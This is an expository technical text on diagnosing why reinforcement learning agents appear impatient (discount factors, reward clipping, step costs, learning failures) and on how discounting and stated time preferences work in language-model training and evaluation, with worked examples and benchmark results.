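The temperature and both rewards cancel in the ratio, which is 0.349 at γ = 0.9 and 0.904 at γ = 0.99. For the agent with γ = 0.99, however, both differences are only about 0.07, so a precise estimate would take tens of thousands of choices.

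If an agent never chooses at random, its choices show only how long it will wait for the later reward before it switches to the immediate one. When the immediate reward is 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 and a later reward of 2 will wait six steps but not seven, and so will an agent with γ = 0.99 and a later reward of 1.068. Doubling the later reward that the learning algorithm receives distinguishes the two, because the first agent will then wait up to 13 steps and the second up to 75.

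An agent may fail abruptly beyond a certain delay for reasons unrelated to γ or the rewards. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a collection of small environments that each test one ability. In one, the agent sees a cue at the first step and must repeat it at the last. An actor-critic agent with a recurrent network, which can carry information from step to step, did well in tasks of up to 30 steps but chose essentially at random in longer ones. Discounting cannot explain this, since the reward arrives at the last step whatever the answer, so the correct answer is best at every γ above 0. The paper attributes the cutoff to training, in which each update reached back only 30 steps.

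### Scaling every amount

If multiplying every nominal reward amount by the same number changes the agent's preference, something other than γ is involved. Scaling the amounts up reveals different faults from scaling them down.

A designer can detect clipping by scaling the rewards down. Suppose rewards are capped at 1, and an agent with γ = 0.99 chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after ten steps. The cap reduces the later reward to 1, so the agent takes the sooner one. Multiplying both amounts by 0.4 gives 0.4 and 0.8, which are below the cap. The agent then waits, because the later reward has a discounted value of 0.72, which is more than the immediate 0.4.

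Scaling up both amounts by the same factor can reveal a fixed step cost. The cost matters less as the amounts grow, so the agent becomes more willing to wait. With a logarithmic reward, the agent becomes less willing to wait as the amounts grow. If the reward is log(1 + amount), an agent with γ = 0.97 waits ten steps for 2 rather than taking 1 now, but takes 100 now rather than waiting ten steps for 200.

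This test cannot detect a reward that is the square root of the amount. Multiplying both amounts by 100 multiplies both rewards by 10, so their ratio and the agent's preference stay the same. Detecting the square root requires a lottery, as described below.

With softmax choice, scaling up both rewards by the same factor makes an agent more consistent without changing which option it prefers. In the ten-step example, the agent with γ = 0.9 takes the sooner option 57.5 per cent of the time, and 95.4 per cent of the time if both rewards are ten times larger at the same temperature. The observer should therefore look for a change in which option the agent chooses more than half the time.

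Researchers have rescaled the rewards of trained agents, mostly to test learning. Van Seijen and colleagues increased rewards a hundredfold, which barely affected their agent. Osband and colleagues repeat bsuite's basic tasks with rewards multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. When they trained DQN with three optimisers (the methods that adjust a network's weights), plain stochastic gradient descent did particularly badly on reward-scaling tests. Adam and RMSProp, which adapt the size of their updates, did better. A change in behaviour after scaling can therefore come from the optimiser, so the designer should check for learning failures before attributing the change to the reward specification.

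### Adding the same delay to both options

If an agent switches from the sooner option to the later one when both move further away, this suggests non-exponential discounting. A step cost does not cause this switch. It makes the value of an option γ^d·(r + K) − K, so moving both options n steps further away multiplies the difference between their values by γ^n, which shrinks the difference but never changes its sign.

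The direction of a switch in preference helps identify its cause. Suppose training episodes last 12 steps and an agent chooses a reward at step 11 over one at step 1. Adding five steps to both delays puts the later reward beyond the end of the episode, and the agent switches to the sooner one. Hyperbolic discounting cannot cause a switch in this direction, so the designer should look for a time limit or a failure to learn about distant states.

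Adding the same delay to both options can move an agent's choices towards 50 per cent without reversing its preference. With ten extra steps on both branches, the softmax agent with γ = 0.9 takes the sooner option 52.6 per cent of the time, down from 57.5 per cent, because the delay shrinks both values.

Lamont and colleagues' hyperbolic planner kept postponing its plans, which is some evidence about artificial agents, although the planner did not have to learn its environment. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) applies the common-delay test to language models, which can read the amounts and delays in a prompt. The paper counts a model as hyperbolic if it prefers a smaller immediate reward to a larger, later one but switches to the larger one when both are far off.

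### Reading the value function

Many agents store value estimates, which can reveal γ and the reward without any choices at all. Suppose the environment contains a single reward r, and the agent is heading for it from d steps away. Its value is V = r·γ^d, and taking logarithms gives

log V = log r + d·log γ.

Plotted against distance, log V is a straight line whose slope gives γ and whose intercept gives the reward.

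| Distance from the later reward | V at γ = 0.9, L = 2 | V at γ = 0.99, L = 0.771 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 1.181 | 0.733 |
| 10 steps | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| 20 steps | 0.243 | 0.631 |

Both agents assign the same value to a reward ten steps away, so their choices match at that distance. Testing them at five steps as well distinguishes the agents, because between five and ten steps the value falls by 41 per cent at γ = 0.9 and by 5 per cent at γ = 0.99.

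The intercept gives the reward the agent learned from, so comparing it with the nominal amount shows how the specification changed the reward. If an outcome worth 10 points has an intercept of 1, the reward was probably clipped, whereas an intercept of 3.16 suggests a square root. Some programs give full weight to a reward received on the next move, which shifts the intercept by log γ but does not change the slope.

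Two distances are enough to calculate γ if log value falls in a straight line with distance, and a third is needed to check that it does. Hyperbolic discounting flattens the line as distance grows, so the apparent γ rises, while a step cost makes the line steeper, so the apparent γ falls. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.15 per step, the values at distances of 1, 6 and 11 steps are 1.83, 1.01 and 0.24. An observer who ignored the cost would calculate a γ of 0.89 from the nearer pair and 0.75 from the farther pair. Subtracting neighbouring values removes K, the constant that the step cost adds. The differences are 0.818 and 0.777, and their ratio is 0.951, or 0.99^5, because the distances are five steps apart.

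This test requires learned values, so it can't be used on an agent that stores only a policy. In an actor-critic agent, the values belong to the critic, whose γ may not describe what the actor learned to do. The designer also has to undo any rescaling of the network's output, such as Pop-Art's. The most important limit is that the learned values may be wrong, in which case the slope describes what the agent learned and not its configured γ.

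*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* ran a similar test on trained agents, comparing the learned values of paths of different lengths with their exact values. Standard bsuite scores cannot include this check because they are based only on behaviour, though Osband and colleagues say researchers may also find it useful to examine an agent's internals.

### Offering lotteries at equal delay

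Suppose the reward is the nominal amount raised to the power α. As with utility curvature in people, an observer who assumes that α is 1 calculates a discount factor of γ^(1/α) instead of γ. If α is 0.5, an agent whose γ is 0.99 appears to have a discount factor of 0.99² = 0.9801, which cuts its apparent effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

A lottery exposes the exponent because it can offer different amounts at the same delay, which makes γ cancel. If the agent is indifferent between x for certain and y with probability p, then x^α = p·y^α, so

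α = log p / log(x/y).

An agent that learns from nominal reward amounts values a 50% chance of a reward of 4 at 2, so it prefers that chance to a guaranteed reward of 1. An agent that learns from the square roots of rewards values the same chance at 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it is indifferent between the two, and the formula gives α = log 0.5 / log 0.25 = 0.5. Raising the apparent discount factor of 0.9801 to the power 0.5 then gives the true γ of 0.99.

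The designer can also measure the reward ratio without assuming a power function. She offers the two original outcomes at the same delay and lowers the probability of the better one until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at a probability of 0.5, the better outcome's reward is twice as large, whatever function produced it. She can then calculate γ from this ratio and the wait at which the agent switches, which she can estimate from softmax choices. If the agent is indifferent at a wait of 6.58 steps, a reward ratio of 2 implies γ = 0.9 and a ratio of 1.068 implies γ = 0.99.

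Standard reinforcement learning agents learn to maximise expected return, so lotteries work better for them than for people. The objection that people have separate attitudes to risk and time doesn't apply to them unless the designer has added a penalty for risk. Both branches must take the same number of steps, even when the lottery gives no reward, or per-step penalties will distort the comparison. The agent also needs enough experience with the lottery to learn its average reward.

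### Exact solutions and training grids

In a small environment whose rules are known, a program can calculate the best policy exactly from the configured γ and the logged rewards. If the best policy is to wait but the trained agent doesn't, the agent has failed to learn that policy. If both take the sooner option, the cause lies in γ, the reward specification or the task itself.

In bsuite's deep sea environment, a failure to learn can look like steep discounting. The agent moves down a grid one row per step, going left or right each time. In a grid with N rows, each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moving right at every step earns an extra reward of 1. With 50 rows and γ = 0.99, moving right all the way has a discounted return of about 0.60, and moving left all the way has a return of 0. An agent that keeps going left avoids a penalty of only 0.0002 per step, so it looks extremely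 impatient, and an observer who assumed perfect learning would infer a γ below about 0.88.

The difficulty is exploration, since an agent choosing at random finds the reward in only one episode in 2^50. Osband and colleagues ran three types of agent on grids of 10 to 50 rows. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which they designed to explore efficiently, still performed well as the grids grew, and plain DQN performed very badly.

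When an exact solution isn't possible, the designer can train agents over a grid of discount factors and reward ratios (r_L/r_S). For a ten-step wait, agents should start waiting once γ exceeds (r_S/r_L)^(1/10), which is 0.960 for a ratio of 1.5, 0.933 for 2, 0.896 for 3 and 0.851 for 5. If the agents' thresholds follow this curve, they are learning correctly. If no agent ever waits, even when γ and the ratio are both high, they have probably never found the later reward. If the thresholds match the curve only after every γ is multiplied by the same fraction, the program may be treating time limits as terminal states.

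The grid should include cases hard enough to be informative. *AIXIjs* (2017), a demonstration of general reinforcement learning agents, uses a chain to test far-sightedness. At every step, the agent can take a reward of 5 and return to the start, or continue towards a reward of 100. When the large reward is six moves away, an agent needs a γ of only about 0.67 to pass, an effective horizon of three steps, but it would need about 0.994 if the reward were 19 moves away.

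*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) changes a reward ratio in a similar environment. Two versions of a chain, with the same goal reward and 40-step limit, differ only in whether a distracting state gives a reward of 0 or 0.01. If the goal remains the better choice at the configured γ, an agent that does worse when the distracting state's reward is 0.01 has a learning problem.

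A task can also remove the effect of γ on the choice by delivering the rewards for both options at the same time. In *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent makes its only decision at the first of 200 steps, and the right action earns a bonus at the end. Random charges collected along the way also affect the final reward, which makes the bonus hard to detect. The paper tracks the learned gap in value between the actions. At γ = 0.99, the correct gap is about 13 per cent of the bonus. If the learned gap stays near zero, the agent hasn't linked its first action to the final reward.

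### What each cause predicts

The table assumes the agent took the sooner option in the original choice. The exact solution uses the agent's own discount function and the rewards it learned from.

| Cause | Shorten the wait | Scale all amounts | Add a common delay | Plot log V against distance | Offer lotteries at equal delay | Solve exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low γ | Waits once the delay is short enough | No change | No reversal | Straight and steep | α = 1 | Sooner |
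| Later reward set below the sooner one | Sooner even with no wait | No change | No reversal | Straight, with a low intercept | Later outcome loses even when certain | Sooner |
| Clipping | Indifferent with no wait | Waits when amounts fall below the cap | No reversal | Straight, with the intercept at the cap | α = 0 above the cap | Sooner |
| Square root of amounts | Waits, but only at shorter delays than the amounts suggest | No change | No reversal | Straight, with the intercept at the root of the amount | α = 0.5 | Sooner |
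| Step cost | Waits once the delay is short enough | Larger amounts favour waiting | No reversal | Steeper with distance | α = 1 | Sooner |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Waits once the delay is short enough | No change | Can switch to later | Flatter with distance | α = 1 | Sooner |
| Learning failure | No fixed pattern | May change | May switch either way | Wrong slope or scattered points | Unreliable | Later |

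No single column separates all the causes. A low γ and a square root give the same results under scaling and a common delay, and only the value plot or a lottery distinguishes them. Faults can also occur together, so a test may find a real fault that did not cause the choice.

### A diagnosis from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an agent with a configured γ of 0.99 can collect 1 point at once or walk thirty steps to an outcome worth 4 points. It takes the 1 point. An observer who assumed that the points were its training reward would conclude that its γ is below 0.955.

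The designer first logs the rewards and finds values of 1 and 2, so some part of the program takes square roots. This shrinks the larger reward, but at γ = 0.99 a reward of 2 after thirty steps is still worth 1.48, more than the smaller reward of 1, so the agent should wait. The exact solution confirms this, which suggests that the problem is in learning.

Next, she reads the agent's values at three distances from the 4-point outcome: 1.33 at ten steps, 0.88 at twenty and 0.59 at thirty. Their logarithms lie on a straight line, so neither hyperbolic discounting nor a step cost is likely. The intercept corresponds to the logged reward of 2, but the slope corresponds to a γ of 0.96, which differs from the configured value.

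So she looks for something in the training program that adds discounting. Episodes start at random places and stop after 33 steps, and the program treats future reward as 0 when time runs out. If each move has a 1 in 33 chance of being the last, the agent learns as though γ were 0.99 × 32/33 = 0.96. Once she corrects how the program handles the time limit and retrains the agent, the slope should return to 0.99 and the agent should wait.

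Raising γ would not have worked, because even at γ = 1 the time limit would have left the later reward worth only 0.79. Raising the later outcome from 4 points to 12 would have made the agent wait, but it would have hidden the fault.

The square root did not cause this choice, but it still needs attention. If the corrected agent can have 1 point now or 1.5 points after thirty steps, it takes the 1 point because the later reward is worth 0.91. If it learned from the points rather than their square roots, the later reward would be worth 1.11 and it would wait.

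### The Discounting Chain

One bsuite environment, the Discounting Chain, makes the agent choose between sooner and later rewards. The agent's first action commits it to one of several chains, each of which gives a reward after a different delay. One chain's reward is slightly larger than the others. Osband and colleagues run the agent for 1,000 episodes and base its score on regret, the reward it missed by not choosing the best chain. They list the experiment as a test of credit assignment, the ability to work out which earlier action led to a reward.

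The paper doesn't give the delays or the size of the bonus. The calculations below assume that the chains give a reward of 1 after 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 steps, except the best chain, which gives 1.1. These settings are worth checking in the installed version's code before anyone uses the thresholds, because the public repository, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, includes a notice that one update will change agents' scores.

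An agent will choose the longest chain when it carries the bonus only if it prefers a reward of 1.1 after 100 steps to a reward of 1 after one step. This requires γ^99 > 1/1.1, so γ must be above 0.99904, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 1,040 steps.

| Delay of the chain with the bonus | γ needed to choose it |
|---|---|
| 1 step | any γ above 0 |
| 3 steps | 0.953 |
| 10 steps | 0.989 |
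| 30 steps | 0.997 |
| 100 steps | 0.9990 |

An agent with γ = 0.99 that learns perfectly should therefore choose the bonus when it comes after 1, 3 or 10 steps and miss it after 30 or 100. Its low regret-based score on the longer chains would not measure credit assignment. A perfectly trained agent can even do worse than one that chooses at random. The random agent would miss an average of 0.08 in reward per episode, whereas an agent that always took the shortest chain would miss 0.1 whenever the bonus was elsewhere.

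The score alone is not enough to identify the cause. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the one-step chain in all five versions. Because clipping removes the bonus, an agent whose program clips rewards at 1 does the same with any γ below 1 and gets an identical score. An agent that can't learn the small difference between distant rewards may score similarly.

The designer can learn more by recording the agent's choice in each version and retraining the agent at γ = 0.9995. If γ was the only problem, the agent should now choose the bonus every time. If rewards are also being clipped, it will keep taking the one-step chain. An agent that chooses inconsistently at this γ has probably failed to learn the chains' values, since their correct values differ only slightly.

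### Inferring a discount factor from designed choices

An observer who knows the rewards can also use designed choices to find the discount factor of someone else's agent. *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi) begins with a game in which one player would benefit from knowing the other's discount factor. The first player, Max, chooses up or down. The opponent, Min, then chooses between two streams of payments to Max and tries to keep the total low.

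| Max's choice | Min's option with the cheaper first payment | Min's option with the dearer first payment |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, then 1 at every step | 1, then −1 at every step |
| Down | 0, then 2 at every step | 1, then −2 at every step |

A short-sighted Min avoids the first payment of 1 and then pays forever, so a patient Max should go down and collect 2 per step. A far-sighted Min makes the first payment to receive money later, so Max should go up and lose only 1 per step.

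The same game can measure Min's discount factor, γ, although Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use it only as motivation. By the discounting formula, Min accepts the first payment after "up" if γ is above 1/3, and after "down" if γ is above 1/5. If Min refuses it after "up" but accepts it after "down", Max can infer that γ is between 1/5 and 1/3. More games with different payments would narrow the range.

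The paper's method takes a single agent's complete policy, the rewards and the transition probabilities, and finds every discount factor γ at which that policy is optimal. It relies on Smallwood's 1966 result that, as γ rises from 0 towards 1, the optimal policy changes only finitely many times, each time in a single state.

The program compares the observed policy with every policy that differs from it in one state, which takes 20 comparisons in a problem with 10 states and 3 actions. Each comparison gives an equation for the γ at which the two policies are equally good. The solutions to these equations are the possible ends of the range of γ over which the observed policy is optimal, and the program then checks whether the policy is optimal between them.

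One policy is usually consistent with a wide range of γ. In the ten-step choice with known rewards of 1 and 2, taking the sooner option shows only that γ is below 0.933. The method can also allow for a suboptimal agent, but this widens the range. If the agent's return may be up to 10 per cent below the optimum, the upper limit rises to 0.943.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues narrow the range by changing the environment repeatedly and keeping only the discount factors that fit every policy. They simulated agents with γ = 0.9 in 20 successive environments, using problems of four sizes, from 10 states and 3 actions to 100 states and 10 actions. For two of the sizes, the final range was 0.90 to 0.90 after rounding. For the other two, it was 0.87 to 0.90 and 0.87 to 0.91.

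These simulations assume that the agent finds the optimal policy after each change and that the observer sees it in full, so they don't show how well the method works when learning fails. They also assume that γ stays the same across environments, which may not hold for people. In experiments by Stan, Faisal and colleagues (2015), people's implicit discounting changed with context, particularly with how complex the environment seemed.

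The assumption that the rewards are known matters most for diagnosis. Suppose an agent has a γ of 0.99 and learns from the square roots of the nominal rewards, but an observer assumes it learns from the nominal amounts. The agent's choices between single rewards will all fit a discount factor of 0.9801. Adding more choices of this kind narrows the observer's estimate around this wrong value without ever contradicting the assumption. A single lottery could contradict it. If the observer offered a certain 1 or an even chance of 3 at the same delay, an agent that learned from nominal amounts would take the chance, which is worth 1.5, but this agent would take the 1 because the chance is worth only 0.87 to it.

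## Time preference in language models

Unlike other reinforcement learning agents, a language model can answer questions such as whether it would take $100 today or $110 in a year. The answer does not measure the discount factor used in training, because the dollars in the prompt are not training rewards and the year is not a number of training steps.

Suppose the model has to reply with "A" or "B", each of which is one token (the word or word fragment a language model produces at each step). If training rewards the reply, the reward arrives equally soon after either letter, so the discount factor γ cannot affect the choice. A model trained at γ = 0, as in MONA, will recommend waiting if its graders approved of such answers. A model that recommends waiting may still cut a long programming task short because its training penalised long attempts.

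### What counts as a step

In language-model training, the effect of γ depends on what the designer treats as one step. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to define a step.

| One step | Steps in an episode | Effect of γ |
|---|---|---|
| A token | Often thousands | Shrinks a final reward heavily for early tokens |
| A response | One for a single question, or one per turn in a longer task | None for a single question, otherwise a discount per turn |
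| A whole interaction | One | None, as if γ were 1 |

A turn is one response from the model followed by feedback, such as the output of a program it ran. If a turn has 500 tokens, a discount factor (γ) of 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9999 per token. Both give an effective horizon of 20 turns, or roughly 10,000 tokens. A discount factor of 0.95 per token would give a horizon of only 20 tokens. Interpreting a value of γ in a configuration file therefore requires knowing whether the program discounts per turn or per token.

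Many recipes for training language models token by token set γ to 1. The reward usually comes once, at the end, and depends on whether the answer is correct. With γ = 0.999 per token, the first token of a 5,000-token answer would receive less than 1 per cent of that reward. Designers also don't need a γ below 1 to keep the return finite, because every answer has a maximum length.

GRPO, a widely used method, samples several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. When researchers apply it to a task with many turns, they often treat the whole interaction as one action. Liu and colleagues point out that this fixes the discount factor γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly. This treatment also gives every turn in an attempt the same credit.

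### Experiments with a discount per turn

Liu and colleagues tested what discounting adds by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model is told whether the hidden number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and needs about log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 turns. Models trained with a smaller discount factor γ took fewer turns, approaching 5.6.

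If the only reward is 1 for the correct guess, then at γ = 0.9 finding the number on turn 6 is worth 0.59 and finding it on turn 12 is worth 0.31. At γ = 1, both are worth 1, so finding it sooner does not increase the return.

Discounting lowered completion rates in AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests across several simulated apps. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran each task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewarded the turn for any increase in the share of checks passed. Removing discounting by raising γ from 0.95 to 1 per turn increased the completion rate by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, respectively. With discounting, the agents made shorter attempts and failed more of the hard tasks.

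Their method also subtracts the average return across all turns of all attempts at a task, which helps explain the harm. Suppose, ignoring the progress rewards, that one attempt succeeds in 10 turns and another in 40. At γ = 0.95, the average return over the 50 turns is 0.51. The first turn has a return of 0.63 in the short attempt and 0.14 in the long one. The first 26 turns of the long attempt fall below the average, so training makes those actions less likely even though the attempt succeeded. At γ = 1, every turn has a return of 1, which equals the average, so subtracting it no longer makes those actions less likely.

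The same comparison included GiGPO, a method with a default γ of 0.95. With the largest model, it completed 57 per cent of the standard test tasks, compared with 75 per cent for GRPO, although GiGPO also received the progress rewards. Ma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to GiGPO's discount factor, though the two scores alone could also be explained by the progress rewards.

Elsewhere the effect of γ is smaller. *Back to the Definition* (2026) reports that as γ increased from 0.8 to 0.99, success rates rose from 95.6 to 96.9 per cent in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and from 76.3 to 81.0 per cent in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In WebShop, success fell from 79.2 per cent at γ = 0.9 to 78.1 at 0.95, so differences of a point or two may be chance. According to the paper, success is lower at low γ because the first steps receive too little of the final reward to learn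 from.

Some designers deliberately apply a discount per turn. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) adds one so that training accounts for the order of turns. Whether this helps presumably depends on the task. In the guessing game, shorter attempts are better, but some AppWorld requests need many turns however well the agent works.

### Why answers can get shorter or longer at γ = 1

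Training can favour some answer lengths over others even when γ = 1. The most direct way to do this without discounting is a length penalty, which works like a step cost. Suppose a 200-token answer is correct 60 per cent of the time and a 2,000-token answer is correct 80 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With a penalty of 0.0002 per token, the expected reward is 0.56 for the short answer and 0.40 for the long one. If the penalty is halved, the long answer has the higher expected reward, at 0.60 compared with 0.58.

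Discounting per token would also favour the short answer if γ were below about 0.99984. Doubling the reward for a correct answer distinguishes discounting from a step cost. With the step cost unchanged, the long answer is then worth 1.20 and the short one 1.16, whereas under discounting the short answer is still worth more.

Turn limits can have a similar effect. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers who use GRPO adjust the maximum number of turns to make their agents efficient. If an agent must stop after ten turns, neither a higher γ nor a larger final reward would teach it to follow a plan that needs fifteen.

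Rewards for individual turns can push in either direction. If a designer gives a reward of 0.1 for every successful tool call and 1 for solving the task, an agent can get 2 from twenty pointless calls. Ma and colleagues' progress reward avoids this by giving nothing for a call that only looks something up, since it passes no new checks. At γ = 1, the progress rewards add up to final progress minus initial progress, however many turns the agent takes.

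The sign of the reward matters when γ is below 1. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the chance p of being correct does not depend on length. An answer of n tokens is then worth about

(2p − 1)·γ^n.

Shorter answers have a higher expected return when the probability p of a correct answer is above one half. When p is below one half, the expected reward is negative, and longer answers are better because they postpone the penalty. With a per-token discount factor of γ = 0.999, the discounted penalty for a wrong answer is 0.90 after 100 tokens but 0.14 after 2,000. A model trained this way could become brief on easy questions and long-winded on hard ones. If the reward for a wrong answer were 0 instead of −1, short answers would be better in both cases.

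Averaging can produce a similar pattern without discounting. The original form of GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length. It therefore penalizes each token of a wrong 2,000-token answer one twentieth as much as each token of a wrong 100-token answer, and it reinforces each token of a correct answer more when the answer is short. Liu and colleagues corrected this length bias before comparing GRPO with other methods.

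PPO, the actor-critic method described earlier, has another setting, λ, that can look like discounting. It controls how strongly the final reward directly affects earlier tokens and how much the update relies on the critic's value estimates instead. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 per token, the final reward's direct effect on a token 100 places before the end is only 0.6 per cent of its effect on the last token. An accurate critic's estimates make up for this, but if the critic is inaccurate, early tokens get a poor training signal even though the objective has no discounting.

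*Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that γ and λ both have to be 1.0 when PPO treats each token as one step. When each turn was one step instead, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 worked well in WebShop. One reason is that an interaction has far fewer turns than tokens, so a value slightly below 1 does little to reduce the first turn's credit for later rewards.

### Discount rates fitted to stated choices

When researchers ask language models about amounts of money paid at different times, they are studying the models' answers, which may reflect human writing about money, later training to give sensible advice, or the wording of the prompt. The answers can still matter, for instance when people ask a model whether to save or spend.

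Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text. They asked each question in both orders, combined the answers into a probability of preferring one outcome to the other, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes contained a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. They also report that a hyperbola closely fits the discount curve of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

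That result is now mostly of historical interest. Averaging over both orders of the options needs care, because a model that always answers "A" will pick each outcome half the time and look the same as a model that is indifferent between the outcomes.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave two small Qwen3 models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people, with 27 choices between a smaller amount today and a larger amount after some days. Fitting the hyperbolic formula to the answers gave discount rates (k) below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for human controls. The models' rates were 3 to 8 times lower, so the models appeared much more patient. A reward loses half its value after 77 days at k = 0.013 and after 200 days at k = 0.005.

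A second test contradicted this. For each question, the researchers raised the later amount, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched to the later payment. When the 4-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning first, it still chose $31 today over $620 in seven days. The reason given in its output was a need for immediate access to the money. Under the hyperbolic formula, that choice requires k above 2.7 per day, more than 500 times the upper limit from the questionnaire.

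Some answers contradicted the reasoning written before them. Told to answer as a person addicted to heroin, the smaller model wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. In another case, it switched to the later amount when that amount rose from $924 to $925, although its reasoning at both amounts favoured taking $47 immediately. In the same role, the 8-billion-parameter model chose to wait 117 days for $54 instead of taking $54 at once, and described waiting as good for impulse control. No positive discount rate fits that choice, which is better explained as part of a story about recovery from addiction than by any value of k.

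### Whether longer waits need larger premiums

A model that discounts money should want a larger premium for a longer wait. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested this with amounts up to $85 and delays up to 180 days. It fitted the probability of choosing the later amount as a function of the delay and the percentage premium. For most models, the fitted pattern did not look like discounting. Qwen3-4B, for example, accepted a smaller premium when the wait was longer.

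The same model handled lotteries well. When it reasoned before answering, it switched from the certain amount to the gamble close to the point where their expected values were equal, and its fitted utility was nearly linear. Utility curvature is therefore unlikely to explain its odd choices between earlier and later rewards. The model could compare amounts and probabilities but did not discount for delay in any regular way.

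Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern most clearly, although turning its reasoning on or off changed the premiums it required. The fitted surfaces are least certain for large premiums at long delays. The experiment tested few of these combinations because part of the design cycled through the delays instead of pairing each one with every amount.

Researchers can also test a stated preference by trying to change it. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models lists of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to state the question at which it would first switch to the later option. The researchers calculated discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95 from the answers. They then compared the average discount factor under prompts to be future-oriented with the average under prompts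 to be present-oriented.

The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial. A small Llama model's answers were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare such models to random number generators.

DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini also favoured later rewards when told to act as a finance minister and earlier ones when told to imagine a disaster. Both clearly followed the instructions, but this makes it harder to say that either has a discount factor of its own. The answer format may also hide inconsistency, because a model that gives a single switching point might have switched back and forth if asked the eight questions separately.

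### The deadline test

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also devised a test that does not depend on how patient a model is. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger amount in ten years, and often added a date by which the outcome had to count. If that date is two years away, the later payment arrives too late to serve the stated purpose, so the model should take the $20,000 whatever its discount factor.

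Researchers in one study gave 30 models 960 prompts each, varying the deadline, the larger amount, the order and labels of the options, and the wording of the situation. They counted an answer as coherent if the model took the earlier payment when the deadline was one, two or five years away.

About half the time, the main model tested, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the payment that would arrive after the deadline. With a two-year deadline, it always picked whichever option came first, so swapping the order changed its choice in every pair of prompts. With deadlines of one and five years, its choice stayed the same after the swap in only 6 per cent of pairs.

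Several larger commercial models did far better. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 were coherent in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. This is the best evidence against the claim that language models cannot reason about delayed outcomes, and it means that we can infer little about large models from failures in small ones.

The answers without a deadline complicate this reply.

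| Model | Coherent with a deadline of one to five years | Takes the later payment when it is listed second | Takes the later payment when it is listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95–100% | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92% | 83% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the deadline test perfectly, but without a deadline its choice depended mostly on which option came second. Its average of 55 per cent for the later payment across the two orders therefore does not indicate near-indifference. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 failed the deadline test but consistently chose the later payment when there was no deadline, so passing one check does not guarantee passing the other.

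Rios-Sialer and colleagues also warn that a model can pass by following a simple rule. The Claude models never took the later payment when the deadline was under ten years away and almost always took it at ten. These choices are correct for the payment dates tested, but a model could make them by treating anything under ten years as short-term, without comparing the deadline with the payment date. At deadlines of 20 and 50 years, the smaller Claude models went back to choosing by position. A better test would move the later payment to three years and see whether the switch moves with it.

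### When a fitted rate is informative

A fitting program will return a discount rate for almost any set of answers. If a questionnaire always lists the immediate amount first, a model that always picks the second option will look as patient as the questionnaire can measure. If the order alternates, the same model will choose the later amount half the time at every delay and every premium, and no discount rate describes that pattern. The rate is informative only if the choices stay the same when the order and labels change, and if the model chooses the later amount less often as the delay grows and more often as the amount grows.

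By this standard, the low rates fitted to the small Qwen3 models mean little, because they summarise the answers to 27 questions but fail to predict what happens when the later amount changes. Rewording the situation also caused instability. It barely affected some of the 30 models but shifted others by more than 20 percentage points.

Without a deadline, the size of the later payment made almost no difference to how often Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose it. The model took the later payment in 93.8 per cent of cases when it was $100,000, 100 per cent when it was $300,000 and 93.8 per cent when it was $500,000. This is less of a failure than it appears, because anyone whose annual discount rate is below about 18 per cent should prefer even $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months, and would therefore choose the later payment at all three amounts. With a two-year deadline, the size of a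 payment that comes too late should not matter either. The model's response to the order of the options is stronger evidence against it.

GPT-5.4 took the later payment more often at the larger amounts, in 62.5 per cent of cases at $100,000 and in all cases at $300,000 and $500,000. A discount rate could describe this behaviour, given the model's perfect score on the deadline test and its fairly small order effect. However, three amounts at one pair of dates are too few to estimate the rate or to choose between an exponential and a hyperbolic curve.

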